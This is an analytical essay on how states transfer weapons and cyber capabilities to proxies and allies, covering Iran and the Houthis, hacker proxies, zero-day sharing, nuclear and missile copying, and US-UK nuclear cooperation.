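The Houthis have often made their own decisions. American officials said in 2015 that Iran had advised the group not to take Sanaa in 2014. In May 2025, after a two-month American bombing campaign, the Houthis agreed with the United States to stop attacking American ships, but the agreement did not cover Israel. A few weeks later the United States bombed Iran. AGSI's *Why the Houthis Entered the War* (2026) says the Houthis stayed on the sidelines, whereas Al Majalla's *Houthis threaten the Red Sea to distract from domestic failures* (2026) says they and Iran fired missiles at Israel in joint, limited strikes. Both accounts are consistent with the Houthis wanting to show support without starting another war with the United States.

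The Houthis' restraint in early 2026 is more surprising, because the war threatened the survival of Iran's government. On 28 February they threatened to resume attacks on shipping, but by mid-March they had attacked nothing outside Yemen. By early April they had struck Israel but still had not attacked ships. AGSI attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of missiles and drones after the 2025 bombing. Responsible Statecraft describes a group that wants to use its weapons on its own timetable. The shortage is a good reason not to treat the delay as disobedience.

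Iran then helped restock them. On 3 July an Iranian airliner made the first direct flight from Tehran to Sanaa in a decade, according to CSIS's *The Houthis Enter the Iran War and Everything Gets Worse* (2026). It was officially there to collect a delegation for Khamenei's funeral, but Yemen's government said it also carried Guards personnel and equipment. On 13 July Saudi Arabia bombed the runways at Sanaa and Hudaydah to stop a second flight, which landed anyway. The Houthis attacked a Saudi airport the same day, and on 23 July they hit two tankers carrying Saudi oil.

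The attacks, whose timing depended on Iranian deliveries, served both Iran and the Houthis. Iran had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, so Saudi Arabia was sending more than 80 per cent of its oil exports through the Red Sea. A Houthi blockade threatened that route too, and the price of oil rose above $100 a barrel. But the Houthis blockaded only Saudi ships, a choice that reflected a Yemeni dispute. AGSI interprets this limit as an attempt to keep the United States and Israel out while the Houthis pressed Saudi Arabia for concessions.

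"Loss of control" is a slightly misleading description, because Iran never closely controlled the Houthis. Toğa (2026), in *Whose war is this?*, argues that Iran's strategy depends less on command than on building up a partner whose interests overlap with its own. Iran has, however, lost some of its ability to make the Houthis stop. A group with local workshops, its own taxes and Chinese parts can survive a cut in supplies for longer than one that waits for finished missiles. Iran accepted this loss of influence in return for a partner that can keep fighting while Iran itself is under attack.

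A patron's lack of control over a proxy matters most in negotiations. Salehyan points out that a patron can offer to end a proxy's violence in exchange for concessions only if it can make the proxy comply, since otherwise the enemy has no reason to make them. CSIS expects that the Houthis would almost certainly not regard an agreement between Iran and the United States as binding on them. They see themselves as an independent Islamic power with as much religious legitimacy as Iran.

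The fighting in late 2026 supports that view. Critical Threats' *Iran Update, November 29, 2026* (2026) describes Houthi advances towards Aden, the Yemeni government's temporary capital, and attacks on 28 November against infrastructure across Saudi Arabia. A Saudi military spokesman said the war could end "tomorrow" if the Houthis returned to a peace plan from 2023. Under that plan, Saudi Arabia would ease restrictions on Houthi ports and airports and pay Houthi civil servants, concessions that Iran could not grant.

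Yemen's government still holds Iran responsible for arming the Houthis and demands that it stop sending weapons and withdraw its advisers, according to Arab News' *Stop arming Houthis, withdraw military experts, Yemen tells Iran* (2026). If Iran complied, the Houthis would probably weaken slowly. Gornall reports that they still have a large stockpile of missiles and drones that can reach targets across Saudi Arabia, although coalition strikes have destroyed launchers, factories and stores.

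## Hacker proxies and the sharing of cyber tools

States also support hackers who act partly on their behalf, for some of the same reasons that Iran arms the Houthis. A hacking tool is software, so a state can keep its own copy and send another abroad without shipping or smuggling anything. Even so, there are few public cases of a government giving its best tools to another government or to a group it does not control. Governments are much more willing to share other things, such as protection from the police, lists of targets and access to networks they have already hacked.

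### Delegation, orchestration and sanctioning

Maurer (2018), in *Cyber Mercenaries*, sorts the relations between states and hackers by how much control the state has. He defines a proxy as an intermediary whose offensive operation a beneficiary enables "knowingly, actively or passively", according to a review of the book by Weber (2018), *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*. This is broader than the usual definition, because it includes hackers whose only help from the state is that it leaves them alone. Maurer describes three relations:

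- **Delegation:** the state hands a task to a group and effectively controls it. American defence contractors, which work under formal contracts, are one example.
- **Orchestration:** the state gives money or practical help to a group that already shares its aims.
- **Sanctioning:** the state knows about the hackers and chooses not to stop them. The word here means approval, not a penalty.

A country can move from one kind of relationship with hackers to another. In Maurer's account, China tolerated patriotic hackers until 2003, supported them for the next decade, and has moved towards delegation under Xi Jinping.

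The best-documented Chinese contractor is Anxun, known as i-Soon. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of its internal files online, including contracts, product manuals and staff chats. A year later the U.S. Department of Justice made public its *Sealed Indictment* of eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. It alleges that i-Soon charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it worked for at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and the Ministry of Public Security, its national police. No court has tested these allegations, because all ten defendants were still at large when the department announced the charges in *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*.

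In practice, i-Soon had more freedom than Maurer's definition of delegation implies. Officers chose some of the victims, but the company hacked others on its own initiative and offered the data to several bureaus. Freelance hackers also sold stolen data through i-Soon, and The Record reports that only some of the freelancers' customers had links to the Chinese government or military.

Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, provides a case of orchestration. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, a December 2025 advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA and foreign partners, concludes that a GRU unit likely helped create Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) in early 2022. CARR is a group of hacktivists, hackers who say they act for a political cause. Suspected GRU officers then likely paid for its attack tools until at least September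 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking*, prosecutors accuse CARR of damaging the controls of public water systems and spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water. CARR at times had more than 100 members, some of them minors.

The GRU's funding gave it only limited control over CARR. According to the advisory, CARR's administrators were unhappy with the funding by late September 2024 and helped set up a new group, Z-Pentest, without the GRU. The prosecutors, however, treat Z-Pentest as another name for CARR and say that the GRU founded, funded and directed it. If the advisory is right, the GRU may have had no say in an attack that November that caused an ammonia leak at a Los Angeles meat plant.

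Sanctioning, in which a state knowingly tolerates hackers' attacks, is common in Russia, where there are many skilled programmers, too few good jobs and weak law enforcement. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers knocked Estonian government, bank and newspaper websites offline, and Russia refused to help Estonia investigate. The advisory says most of today's pro-Russian hacking groups have no direct ties to the government.

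Iran is harder to classify. Maurer treats it as an orchestrator because, since 2012, it has paid and coordinated students who used to hack on their own. But some of its apparent proxies are really officials, so Iran transfers nothing to an outside group when it uses them. According to CSIS's *Beyond Hacktivism*, CyberAv3ngers presented itself as a group of activists protesting against Israel's actions in Gaza, and the US Treasury later imposed sanctions on six officials of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command for directing the group's attack.

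### Protection and targets

Protection is the easiest help a state can give, since it only has to refrain from making arrests. It also makes the state's role easier to deny. The FBI (2025) says that China's use of private companies and freelancers gives its government "a layer of plausible deniability". But hackers may provoke a crisis the state did not want, or spread dangerous skills. According to Weber, Maurer argues that these risks give governments their own reasons to tighten control.

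States also give up little by telling hackers whom to attack. According to prosecutors, Chinese police officers told i-Soon to attack a dissident in the United States and a New York newspaper, and someone using an alias linked to at least one GRU officer told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to choose. DomainTools' *The Pro-Iran Hacktivist Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes a loose collection of groups that share target lists, rented attack services and data from old breaches, none of which requires a state to reveal an advanced capability.

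### Access to hacked networks

A hacker who has broken into a network can also let someone else in. The recipient gets access to only that network and doesn't learn how the hacker broke in, so the hacker gives away much less than by sharing methods. In May 2017, according to the i-Soon indictment, a Chinese police officer gave the company the administrator's password for the New York newspaper's website.

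The clearest technical evidence comes from Ukraine, where the Slovak security company ESET reported in September 2025 the first known cases of two Russian groups, Gamaredon and Turla, working together. Gamaredon has broken into hundreds or thousands of computers and makes little effort to hide, while Turla is far more selective. ESET had found Turla on only seven machines in Ukraine in 18 months. ESET's *Gamaredon X Turla collab* describes four machines that both groups had entered by February 2025, Gamaredon apparently first. On one of them, a Gamaredon tool restarted Turla's spyware. In April and June, Gamaredon's tools also installed Turla's spyware.

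ESET considered two other explanations and judged both unlikely. Turla could have hijacked Gamaredon's systems, as it had previously hijacked those of Iranian and Pakistani groups. Or Gamaredon could have had its own copy of Turla's spyware, but ESET doubts that such a careless group would have used it on so few machines. More likely, Gamaredon let Turla in and kept no copy of the spyware. The two groups belong to different centres of the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service. The case therefore shows cooperation inside one agency and is weak evidence of whether Russia would give a foreign partner the same access.

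Two Chinese groups have cooperated in a similar way, according to Trend Micro's *The Rise of Collaborative Tactics Among China-aligned Cyber Espionage Campaigns*. The security company found that a group it calls Earth Estries gave another, Earth Naga, access to a mobile-phone retailer in the Asia-Pacific region in November 2024 and to a Southeast Asian government agency in March 2025. In both cases Earth Estries installed spyware linked to Earth Naga.

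Trend Micro infers collaboration only if it finds no sign that one group hijacked the other, both groups' malware runs in the same process or network session, and the second group's malware or servers do not belong to the first. These conditions rule out many coincidences, but the group names are a security company's labels for patterns of tools and behaviour, so Earth Estries and Earth Naga could be two teams in one organisation. Trend Micro has seen few such handovers and suspects that the risk of exposure limits them to a small number of groups.

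### Shared malware

Several advanced Chinese groups use ShadowPad, the spyware that Earth Estries installed for Earth Naga. Trend Micro's *Inside Shadow-Earth-053* describes a more recent campaign against governments and defence organisations in Asia. A second, related group had broken into nearly half of the targets, and the two groups' tools included identical files.

Two groups with identical tools may have the same supplier, so the match does not prove that one gave the tools to the other. One such supplier was i-Soon, a company that sold hacking software to its government customers and trained police officers to hack without its help. In 2018, according to the indictment, police used one of its tools to get into the email account of an employee at a second New York newspaper. i-Soon's tools passed from a private company to the state, whereas Iran's missiles went from the state to its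 proxies.

A Russian state body has given a tool called DDoSia to almost anyone willing to use it. Employees of the body, an internet-monitoring centre established by presidential decree, helped develop the program for the hacktivist group NoName057(16). Volunteers around the world downloaded it, and the group paid the most active ones in cryptocurrency. DDoSia overloads websites with traffic and does not depend on a secret flaw, so its makers lost little by sharing it.

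### How use spoils a secret flaw

The most closely guarded tools exploit zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Public evidence that states share zero-days is thin. i-Soon advertised a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", but this was a sales claim, and the hacks in the indictment mostly relied on deceptive emails. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required software makers to report new flaws to the government within two days, so officials could pass some to hackers. In July 2025 Microsoft named three China-based groups that had attacked its SharePoint software through recently discovered flaws, possibly starting the day before Microsoft released its first fix. It is not publicly known whether the groups shared the flaws, got them from a common source or found them separately.

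States have good reason to keep such flaws to themselves. Each use leaves traces that a defender may find. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw and fixes it, the tool stops working for everyone on computers that have the fix. Some researchers therefore call cyber weapons single-use, according to *Cyber Warfare*. The term is slightly too strong, because many owners are slow to install fixes. The groups in the Asian campaign that Trend Micro described broke into Microsoft email servers whose owners had not installed them.

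In a simple model, sharing a flaw with more users shortens the expected time until it is exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that one user would expose a flaw after 24 months on average, with a constant risk of 1/24 each month. If three equally careful users act independently, their risks add up to 3/24, or 1/8, so the expected time to exposure falls to 8 months. For *n* such users, it is 24/*n* months.

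On the same assumptions, the chance that the flaw stays secret for a full year falls from about 61 per cent with one user to 22 per cent with three. Sharing also doesn't increase total use, because three users get 8 months each instead of one user getting 24. The supplier gives up 16 months of its own use to its two partners. It should share only if it values their operations highly or gets something else in return.

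Sharing is riskier when the partner is careless. If a supplier shares the flaw with just one partner, and that partner alone would expose it in 6 months, the expected time until exposure falls to 4.8 months. This would give Turla a strong reason to keep its best tools from a group as noisy as Gamaredon.

Sharing takes less away from a flaw's useful life if the flaw probably won't last long anyway. Suppose outside researchers would also find it in 24 months on average, whether or not anyone used it. The flaw would then last an average of 12 months with one user and 6 with three, so sharing would halve its life instead of cutting it by two-thirds. A supplier should therefore be more willing to share older tools, or flaws that others are likely to find soon.

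### Why states share skills more readily than tools

Max Smeets (2022) applies similar reasoning to transfers between states. He divides an offensive cyber capability into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, a tool is software a hacker uses to work inside a network, and infrastructure includes the servers an operation runs through.

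Exploits and tools are the easiest parts of a cyber capability to copy, but Smeets argues that states have little reason to transfer them. They have a short life, and sharing them can help someone track operations, since a partner that has studied a tool could recognise it when the supplier uses it elsewhere. Training people, lending infrastructure or helping to build an organisation does not make the supplier's own arsenal less effective. If states transfer anything, Smeets expects it to be this kind of help, which lets the recipient develop its own tools but still leaves it much of the work. His book *No Shortcuts* argues that many states find the barriers to cyber conflict too high, and that transfers from other states or companies can lower them only partly.

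Smeets also expects states to be less willing to transfer tools for causing damage than tools for spying. A spying tool can stay hidden for years, but an attack that shuts down a factory prompts an investigation. His earlier article, *A Matter of Time*, suggests that the short life of cyber weapons may explain why states use them less than spying tools. It also argues that this short life benefits great powers.

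The Russian and Chinese cases fit this theory fairly well, although they are not transfers between states. When Gamaredon let Turla into a computer, Turla did not have to give its spyware away. Chinese groups share malware more freely, but they apparently serve the same government, which gains from the extra spying and bears the loss if a tool stops working. Two governments would divide those gains and losses.

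Close allies are a partial exception. Canadian documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American contractor, describe a hacking platform shared by the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, also counts tools, expertise and training from allied military intelligence services as one way for a state to build a hacking programme. States that could not rely on such help have turned to commercial suppliers. These suppliers have different incentives from governments, because each new customer brings in money that can fund the next tool.

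Secrecy makes the theory hard to test. A successful transfer would leave little public evidence, and outsiders who later found the tool might mistake the recipient for the supplier.

### Stuxnet as joint use

Two states can also run an operation together, so that neither has to give the other a weapon to use as it likes. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Neither the United States nor Israel has formally admitted responsibility. American press reports from 2011 and 2012, based largely on unnamed officials, describe a joint programme that began under George W. Bush. The partners reportedly tested the malware on centrifuges of the model A.Q. Khan had sold, including some that Libya had given up. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 and early 2010.

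According to those reports, the United States brought Israel in partly for its technical skill and its intelligence on Natanz. It also hoped that including Israel would persuade it not to bomb Iran's nuclear sites.

Two governments that run one operation against one target can face less risk of exposure than two that use the same flaws separately, but each still depends on the other's care. Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz, and security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Microsoft then fixed the four previously unpatched Windows flaws that Stuxnet relied on. Some American officials reportedly blamed an Israeli change to the code for the spread, but no public evidence has settled who was at fault.

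### Iran and Hezbollah

Iran has worked with Hezbollah's hackers, but there is no clear public proof that it gave them its tools. In November 2023 hackers attacked Ziv Hospital in northern Israel. Israel's cyber directorate said that Iran's intelligence ministry had carried out the attack "with the involvement of" a Hezbollah unit called Lebanese Cedar, according to Israel Hayom (2023). Dark Reading's *Israel Blames Iran for Hospital Data Breach* (2023) reports that the hackers failed to disrupt the hospital but stole about 500 gigabytes of medical data. In its public statement, the directorate did not explain what each side contributed, so Hezbollah may have supplied people or access without ever holding Iranian software.

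In April 2024 the head of the directorate said that Iranian and Hezbollah groups were cooperating to attack Israel "in every sector", according to the International Crisis Group (2024). Israel is at war with both and has an interest in presenting them as a single enemy, but Iran and Hezbollah are military allies, so some cooperation in hacking is likely.

More recently, two research groups have described BQT.Lock as an offensive cyber arm of Hezbollah with direct ties to Iran's cyber apparatus, according to JNS's *Report links Hezbollah to global ransomware group*. BQT.Lock uses ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One of the research groups, Israel's Alma centre, says in *Hezbollah in the Digital Sphere* that BQT.Lock's alleged leader studied computer engineering in Beirut and may have used knowledge and systems from his civilian jobs to help Hezbollah.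 If so, Hezbollah acquired at least part of this capability without any transfer from Iran.

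## How recipients learn, copy and re-export

A recipient can re-export a weapon it cannot make. Egypt sent Soviet Scud missiles to North Korea, but each one it sent reduced its own stock. A recipient that wants to supply others for years must learn to produce the weapon, which usually takes much longer than the original delivery.

### Tacit knowledge

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied what it takes to turn a nuclear design into a working weapon. In an essay in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they argue that people mostly acquire tacit knowledge, the unwritten part of a skill, by working alongside someone who has it. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of several national programmes.

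The designers said that even their best computer models only approximated a nuclear explosion, so they needed judgment to know which results to trust. One had tried and failed to put this knowledge into a classified textbook. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Factory workers had similar skills. In one bonding process, no instrument matched the human eye at recognising when a metal surface was clean enough.

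The Soviet Union tried to copy the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. It had a diagram and a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. Soviet scientists still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and they took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people but eventually needed many times that number.

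Britain had Fuchs and about twenty others who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took five years to build an atomic bomb. None of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Britain eventually changed the design.

These histories probably overstate how hard design is, because both countries also had to build the industry that made their plutonium. The interviewed designers had a motive to stress the importance of judgment, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both problems.

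The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, however, provides some evidence that people can design a bomb without prior weapons experience. According to Nautilus, the American laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no such experience to design one from unclassified material, and they produced a credible design. But they never had to build it, and many of the British and Soviet difficulties came in building the bomb.

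Tacit knowledge can become less important as manufacturers build skills into machines. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of a method for copying DNA that once needed a technician with "golden hands" and now runs on equipment any laboratory can buy. In the 1980s, Iraq tried to use purchased technology in place of tacit knowledge, acquiring vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and weapons-related computer programs. By 1991 it still had no practical bomb design, which MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute to a shortage of skilled people.

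Visiting experts can supply some of the knowledge that machines and drawings leave out, but they may also reveal secrets. Ding (2024) finds in *Keep your enemies safer* that the United States shared simple safeguards against nuclear accidents and unauthorised launches with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but that sharing complex ones required scientists to work together closely. American and Russian scientists built enough trust to do this after the Cold War, but the United States withheld complex safeguards from China and Pakistan.

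### Whether nuclear help speeds up a programme

Kroenig argues in *Importing the Bomb* that sensitive nuclear assistance overcomes many of these difficulties. A recipient gets a proven design and can have the supplier's technicians help run its plants. It may also spend less and finish before other governments can stop it.

Kroenig tested this on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them at a given time:

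*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁ × assistance + *b*₂ × industrial capacity + other factors)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline risk, and assistance equals 1 if the state has ever received sensitive nuclear help and 0 otherwise. Kroenig estimated *b*₁ at 2.09. Since exp(2.09) is about 8.1, help made a state roughly eight times as likely to get the bomb. The multiplier was about four among only the 18 states with weapons programmes, and about thirteen when he compared recipients with otherwise similar states that had received no help.

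The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received help. When Kroenig dropped any two of those three from the data, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Even with all three included, the standard error implies that the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28.

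Suppliers may also choose recipients that are likely to succeed anyway. Kroenig matched countries on income, industry, rivalries and other measurable traits, but he could not match them on the quality of their scientists or how badly their leaders wanted a bomb. His variable covers only help that a supplier state gives, so the Soviet Union, which worked from stolen documents, counts as having received none.

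Industrial capacity had a larger estimated effect than nuclear assistance on whether states acquired nuclear weapons. States that made steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about thirty times as likely to acquire them as similar states below that threshold. Nine of Kroenig's twelve recipients of assistance had not acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, although one of the nine, North Korea, did so later.

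Kroenig and Fuhrmann may disagree about civil nuclear help partly because they measured different things. Kroenig looked at whether a state had ever received help to build a reactor, and in some versions of his model such help lowered the risk. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* used civil nuclear agreements, many of which never led to a reactor, and found a higher risk, especially for states facing security threats.

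The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that help can slow a programme. His main example is the centrifuge design that A.Q. Khan stole. URENCO had already abandoned it, the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Khan did not know why its designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge but dropped it for Khan's, which took six years to complete. The physicist Scott Kemp puts the average for simpler, home-grown centrifuges at two years.

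Iran and Libya then ran into the same difficulties as Pakistan. Iran recognised that the design was poor but could not test a centrifuge with a new design until 2009. Because Khan's customers shared a design, they also needed the same parts, which made the shipments easier for foreign intelligence services to recognise.

Kemp's figures do not prove that Pakistan would have finished in two years without the theft. Countries that built simpler centrifuges may have had better workshops, and simpler centrifuges enrich less uranium. North Korea is a partial exception to Montgomery's argument. It copied the better of Khan's two models and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, but its first bomb did not depend on these centrifuges.

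Kroenig and Montgomery disagree partly because nobody knows what recipients would have achieved alone. Kroenig counts Pakistan as a success for Chinese help, while Dennis thinks China's bomb design and uranium hardly sped Pakistan up, since its engineers still had to learn how to build the device. American officials said Pakistan's engineers took several years to master implosion even with a proven design. They might have needed far longer without one. Montgomery also points out that the states that seek help are often the least able to use it. If so, simply comparing recipients with other states would make help look less useful than it is, whereas suppliers' choice of promising partners biases the comparison in the opposite direction.

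On balance, help seems most valuable to a state that already has the engineers to correct it, as Israel did and Libya did not.

### The Scud from Egypt to Yemen

Missiles have been copied through a longer chain than nuclear weapons have. The Scud-B was well suited to copying because the Soviet Union had designed it around 1960 for mass production. It had a steel body and a single engine that burned kerosene with nitric acid, and its guidance system was crude by later standards.

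| Step | Date | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union supplies Scud-Bs to Egypt | 1973 | |
| Egypt sends a few to North Korea | Between 1976 and 1981 | 3 to 8 |
| North Korea test-fires its first copies | 1984 | 3 to 8 |
| North Korea begins exporting them to Iran | 1987 | 3 |
| North Korea successfully tests the larger Nodong | 1993 | 6 |
| Pakistan and Iran test their own versions of the Nodong | 1998 | 5 |
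| Iran tests the Qiam-1, a redesigned Scud | 2010 | 12 |
| The Houthis fire Qiam-type missiles at Saudi Arabia | 2017 | 7 |

North Korea first reproduced the Scud-B, then lengthened its fuel tanks and lightened its warhead to make the Scud-C. The Nodong was harder to make because it needed a new engine with about twice the thrust. Pakistan's version of the Nodong is called the Ghauri, and Iran's is called the Shahab-3.

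Pakistan and Iran had probably learned less than those first flights in 1998 suggest. Many analysts believe that the first Ghauri was a repainted North Korean missile, or one that Pakistan had assembled from North Korean parts. The first Shahab-3 exploded in flight, and Iran did not declare the missile operational until 2003. Iran then made its own changes, including lighter bodies and longer ranges, which are clearer evidence that its engineers understood the design.

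North Korea may not have done all the copying alone either. The German rocket engineers Robert Schmucker and Markus Schiller doubt that it could have mastered the Scud with so few test flights, and suspect that it received Soviet parts or engineers. North Koreans had also worked with Chinese designers on a missile in the late 1970s. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport from leaving for North Korea. It is not publicly known how many others had already gone. If Schmucker and Schiller are right, North Korea found the Scud easy to copy partly because people who had built it came to help.

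Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, expected missile and nuclear networks to depend on a few central suppliers because their customers lacked tacit knowledge. This describes the Khan network fairly well, but it fits Iran's missile programme less well after 2010. By then, Iran could redesign a missile it had once imported and supply the new version to a group it backed.

### The Su-27 and its engines

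China received its first Su-27 fighters from Russia in 1992. In 1996 it bought a licence to assemble 200 more, and the first one assembled in Shenyang flew in 1998. Russia continued to supply the engines and radars. China stopped taking kits after about 100 aircraft and developed the J-11B, which looked almost the same but had Chinese electronics. A prototype was flying by about 2004, so China took roughly six years to go from assembling the aircraft to building its own version. Russia complained that the J-11B violated the licence.

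The engine took far longer. China started work on the WS-10 in the late 1980s, before it had any Su-27s, to replace imported engines. Early production engines were so unreliable that the air force kept buying Russian ones. China began using the WS-10 in large numbers of twin-engined fighters only after about 2010. It took nearly another decade to adopt it widely in the J-10, which has a single engine and usually crashes if that engine fails.

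A jet engine is hard to copy because engineers can learn little about how to make a part by examining a finished one. Turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal, with narrow cooling channels inside and a ceramic coating outside. An engineer can cut a blade open and measure its shape and composition, but still has to find out by trial and error how fast to cool the casting and which flaws are safe to ignore.

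Engines also determined whom China could supply. The JF-17 fighter, which China developed with Pakistan, used a Russian engine, so China needed Russia's consent to deliver the aircraft to Pakistan. China did not need that consent for the J-10s it delivered in 2022, which had Chinese engines.

### Iran's copied drones

Iran copied American drones without a licence, drawings or any help from the maker. In December 2011 it obtained an RQ-170, a secret jet-powered reconnaissance drone that had come down largely intact on Iranian territory. It displayed a replica in May 2014. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and Israeli officers who examined the wreckage said the design was based on the RQ-170.

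Iran reproduced the American drone's tailless shape, but there is little public evidence that it reproduced the sensors, secure data links or radar-absorbing materials. Its version was still useful because Iran could fit it with its own cameras or bombs. A country that copies a technology may need much less from it than the original user did, so a partial copy can be enough.

Iran copied the ScanEagle more quickly. This small American surveillance drone weighs about 20 kilograms and runs on a piston engine. Iran announced in December 2012 that it had captured one, although the US Navy said none of its ScanEagles were missing. By October 2013 Iran had copied the drone and given a copy to the head of Russia's air force. Iran's copy of the RQ-170 reportedly reached Russia only in 2022, and Russia has relied far more on the simpler Shahed-136, which it now makes itself. The United States has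 since copied the Shahed and sent its version to the Middle East in December 2025.

### Whether complexity prevents copying

Andrea and Mauro Gilli offer a general theory of these differences in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argue that as weapons have become more complex, rising powers have gained less of an advantage from copying the leader and avoiding its mistakes. Many scholars had assumed that rising powers could catch up cheaply this way.

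Aircraft are hard to copy partly because their parts affect one another. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact, and one with 1,000 parts has nearly half a million. Most pairs in a real aircraft do not interact, but designers need years of testing to find the ones that do. Much of what they learn stays in the habits of large organisations and never appears in the drawings, so a spy who steals the drawings does not get it.

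The Gillis compare Germany's effort to match the British battleship *Dreadnought* with China's effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Britain launched *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships in service within about four years because its shipbuilders and steelmakers already had most of the necessary skills. China had a much harder time, even though Chinese hackers had stolen American aircraft data. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, with Russian engines, and the Gillis judged it clearly inferior.

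China's progress since then has weakened their example. It has built more J-20s than the 187 F-22s that entered American service, and has replaced the J-20's Russian engines with the Chinese WS-10. A J-20 flew with a more powerful Chinese engine, the WS-15, in 2023. Two new Chinese tailless combat aircraft were seen flying in December 2024, and China could not have copied them from any foreign aircraft in service. In May 2025 Pakistan used Chinese-made J-10s to shoot down Indian aircraft, reportedly including a French-made Rafale.

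The Gillis can answer that China succeeded by spending heavily on its own laboratories and factories for more than thirty years, rather than by catching up cheaply. The history of the WS-10 supports this answer. But it makes their theory less useful for predicting the balance of power, since a patient and wealthy imitator can still catch up. The theory also becomes hard to test if every failure counts as evidence that copying is difficult and every success as innovation.

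The comparison with the F-22 also sets a high standard. China does not need an aircraft that matches it in every respect to threaten American forces near its coast, and Iran can be useful to the Houthis with much less advanced weapons. Complexity therefore protects a leading state's best weapons more than it limits the spread of adequate ones.

### What makes re-export likely

The cases support only a rough ranking of what helps recipients copy and re-export technology, because there is no large dataset of re-exports and failed attempts at copying attract less attention than successful ones. An industrial base matters most. North Korea was poor, but it had steelworks, machine shops and an arms industry before the Scuds arrived. Libya had money and received many deliveries, but it never made a centrifuge it could have resold.

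How long a capable recipient takes to copy or export a weapon depends largely on how simple the weapon is. Iran copied a ScanEagle drone within a year, and North Korea was exporting Scud missiles within about a decade of receiving them, whereas China needed about thirty years to export a fighter with a Chinese-made high-performance engine. Visiting experts can shorten this time, as they may have done for North Korea, but suppliers usually hide the visits, and the time saved is hard to measure.

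Documents have a more mixed effect. Soviet and Pakistani engineers still needed years of work after receiving them, and a poor set may have misled the Pakistanis. But a recipient can sell a design without building it first, as Khan's network could with the Chinese warhead design.

These features indicate who could re-export a weapon, but not who will. Pakistan has had the Ghauri, which is based on a North Korean missile, since 1998 and is not publicly known to have sold it to anyone. Iran began with the same missile and has armed several groups and one major power.

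## How allies share nuclear and naval technology and keep control of it

A supplier that fears copying and re-export can still share technology by relying on retained control, which means any arrangement that limits what a recipient can do with a technology after delivery. The United States has used such arrangements with Britain since the 1950s and is now adapting them for Australia and perhaps for South Korea.

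### Britain's exclusion and return

In August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged the British atomic bomb project with the larger American one. Neither country could use the bomb against a third without the other's consent. In a second document, in 1944, the two leaders promised to continue the collaboration after the war. Roosevelt died the next April, and when a British officer brought up the document in June, American officials could not find their copy.

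Congress ended the exchange with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which made passing atomic secrets punishable by death, even if the recipient was an ally. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, neither Congress nor President Harry Truman knew how closely Britain had been involved in the wartime project. The arrest that year of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, also increased opposition to sharing.

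In 1949 the United States offered Britain the use of some American bombs if Britain cut back its own programme. Britain refused because it did not want to depend on another state for such a weapon, and a British counter-offer failed after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs in February 1950. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952. Four weeks later the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device, and the congressional committee on atomic energy saw little to gain from sharing with a partner so far behind.

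Two events in the autumn of 1957 changed this. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which shocked the American public. President Dwight Eisenhower met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, later that month and promised to ask Congress to relax the law. Then, on 8 November, Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb after disappointing attempts that summer. In mid-1958 Congress changed the law to allow the exchange of weapons data, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, a condition that only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958.

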